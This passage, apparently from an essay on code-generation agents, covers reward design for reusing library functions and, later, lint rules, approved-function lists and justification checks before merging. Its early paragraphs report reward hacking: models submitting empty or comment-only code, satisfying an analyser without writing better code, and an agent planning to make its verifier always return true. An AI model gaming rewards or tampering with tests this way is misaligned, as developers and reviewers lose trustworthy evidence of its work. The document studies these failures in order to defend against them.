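The useless call scores best because it earns the full reward for reuse without the risk of relying on the library. Training would therefore push the model towards making such calls. The resulting code would be slightly worse than a plain rewrite, since a reviewer who sees the familiar function name may assume that the function protects the program. The replacement test from the previous section would catch these calls, but it needs extra test runs for each attempt.

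A model could also learn to disguise its rewrites. If it rewrote a function's helpers along with the function itself, it would escape the 80% rule in RepoReuse, and the reward would have led to more rewriting. Since $d$ only covers functions that suit the task, training would also need a penalty for calling unsuitable ones.

Dropping the test result from the reward would be much worse. An empty file rewrites nothing, so it has $d = 0$ and would score a perfect 1. This has happened with other measures of quality. Kadam reports that REAL's developers, whose method trains models for security and maintainability, found that "optimizing for code quality alone leads to reward hacking", with the model submitting empty code or only comments. The reinforcement-learning methods in Kadam's review that avoid this combine the quality score with a measure of correctness.

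Kadam trained two Gemma 4 models with a reward that combined tests and analyser warnings, and neither collapsed. Both models' code had about 14 fewer maintainability problems per thousand lines. The larger model lost at least 7.7 points on an old benchmark that it may have seen in training, but neither model clearly got worse on new contest problems. However, independent ratings of the code hardly improved, which suggests that the models learned to satisfy the analyser more than to write better code.

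A correctness term isn't a complete safeguard either, because a model can cheat on the tests. Kadam cites one training run in which an agent planned to change the function that verified its work so that it always returned true.

### Checks outside the model

A project that uses somebody else's model can't change its rewards, but it can check the code before merging it. Three kinds of check seem useful for rewritten functions:

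| Check | What it could catch | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Lint rules for sensitive operations | Known faulty patterns, or any direct use of a restricted operation | Indirect test: models fix most of what an analyser flags |
| A list of approved functions | Rewrites by an agent that didn't know about the function | Indirect test: lists of an agent's own functions |
| A required reason for each rewrite | Rewrites that nobody can justify | Argument only |

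A lint rule is a pattern that a program searches for each time the code changes. This one, for the tool Semgrep, would flag the faulty upload check:

```yaml
rules:
  - id: path-compared-as-text
    languages: [python]
    severity: ERROR
    message: Resolve the path and call is_relative_to().
    pattern: str($PATH).startswith(...)
```

`$PATH` stands for any expression and `...` for any arguments. The rule would also flag harmless code, such as a check that a version number starts with 3. It would miss `str(path)[:12] == "/srv/uploads"`, which has the same flaw.

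Restricting an operation is often easier than recognising every bad way of guarding it. A project could require upload code to open users' files through one function, say `open_upload()`, and forbid direct calls to `open()` everywhere else in that code. No matter how an agent writes its own path check, its code eventually has to open the file, and the rule catches it there. The same approach works for database queries and for starting other programs. It works less well for comparing secret tokens, because code uses `==` for so many other comparisons.

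The closest test of lint rules is an experiment by Kadam in which models revised their code after receiving an analyser's warnings. For all four models, this cut both maintainability and security warnings per thousand lines by over 60%. But a model judge rated the revised code lower than code from a second method, in which the same models generated several versions and the one with the fewest warnings was kept. The two methods did about equally well on a benchmark that runs tests and attacks against the code. An agent that gets a lint error will probably remove whatever triggered it. It may do this by calling the approved function or by writing its own another way, so the error message should name the function to call.

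An approved-function list does the same thing before the agent starts. It might have a dozen lines, each giving a task, the function to use and any restriction on its use, such as "compare secret tokens: `hmac.compare_digest()`, ASCII text or bytes only". The nearest evidence comes from Ma and colleagues, who tested a list of interfaces together with encouragement to reuse them. This combination more than doubled one model's reuse of its own functions but made it search less for others. A short list of security functions could have the same drawback, so it should include a note that it is incomplete.

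Long lists cost money in every session, and Anthropic recommends keeping `CLAUDE.md` short and moving detailed guidance into separate files that the agent loads when needed. That is reasonable for most guidance, but an agent that doesn't realise it is writing security code won't open the file that lists security functions. The few most important entries probably belong in `CLAUDE.md`.

As a last check, if a change adds a function that resembles an existing one, or breaks a lint rule, the agent has to name the existing function and say why it doesn't fit. A human reviewer would then at least know that an alternative exists, although a model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything.

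A better version would have the agent submit an input on which the existing function does the wrong thing. An agent that refuses to use `compare_digest()` for public user names could submit `Zoë`, and the build could run the function and confirm that it raises an error. An agent that can't find such an input would call the existing function by default. Some good reasons, such as a package being too slow or having an unsuitable licence, can't be shown with a failing input, so a person would have to judge those.
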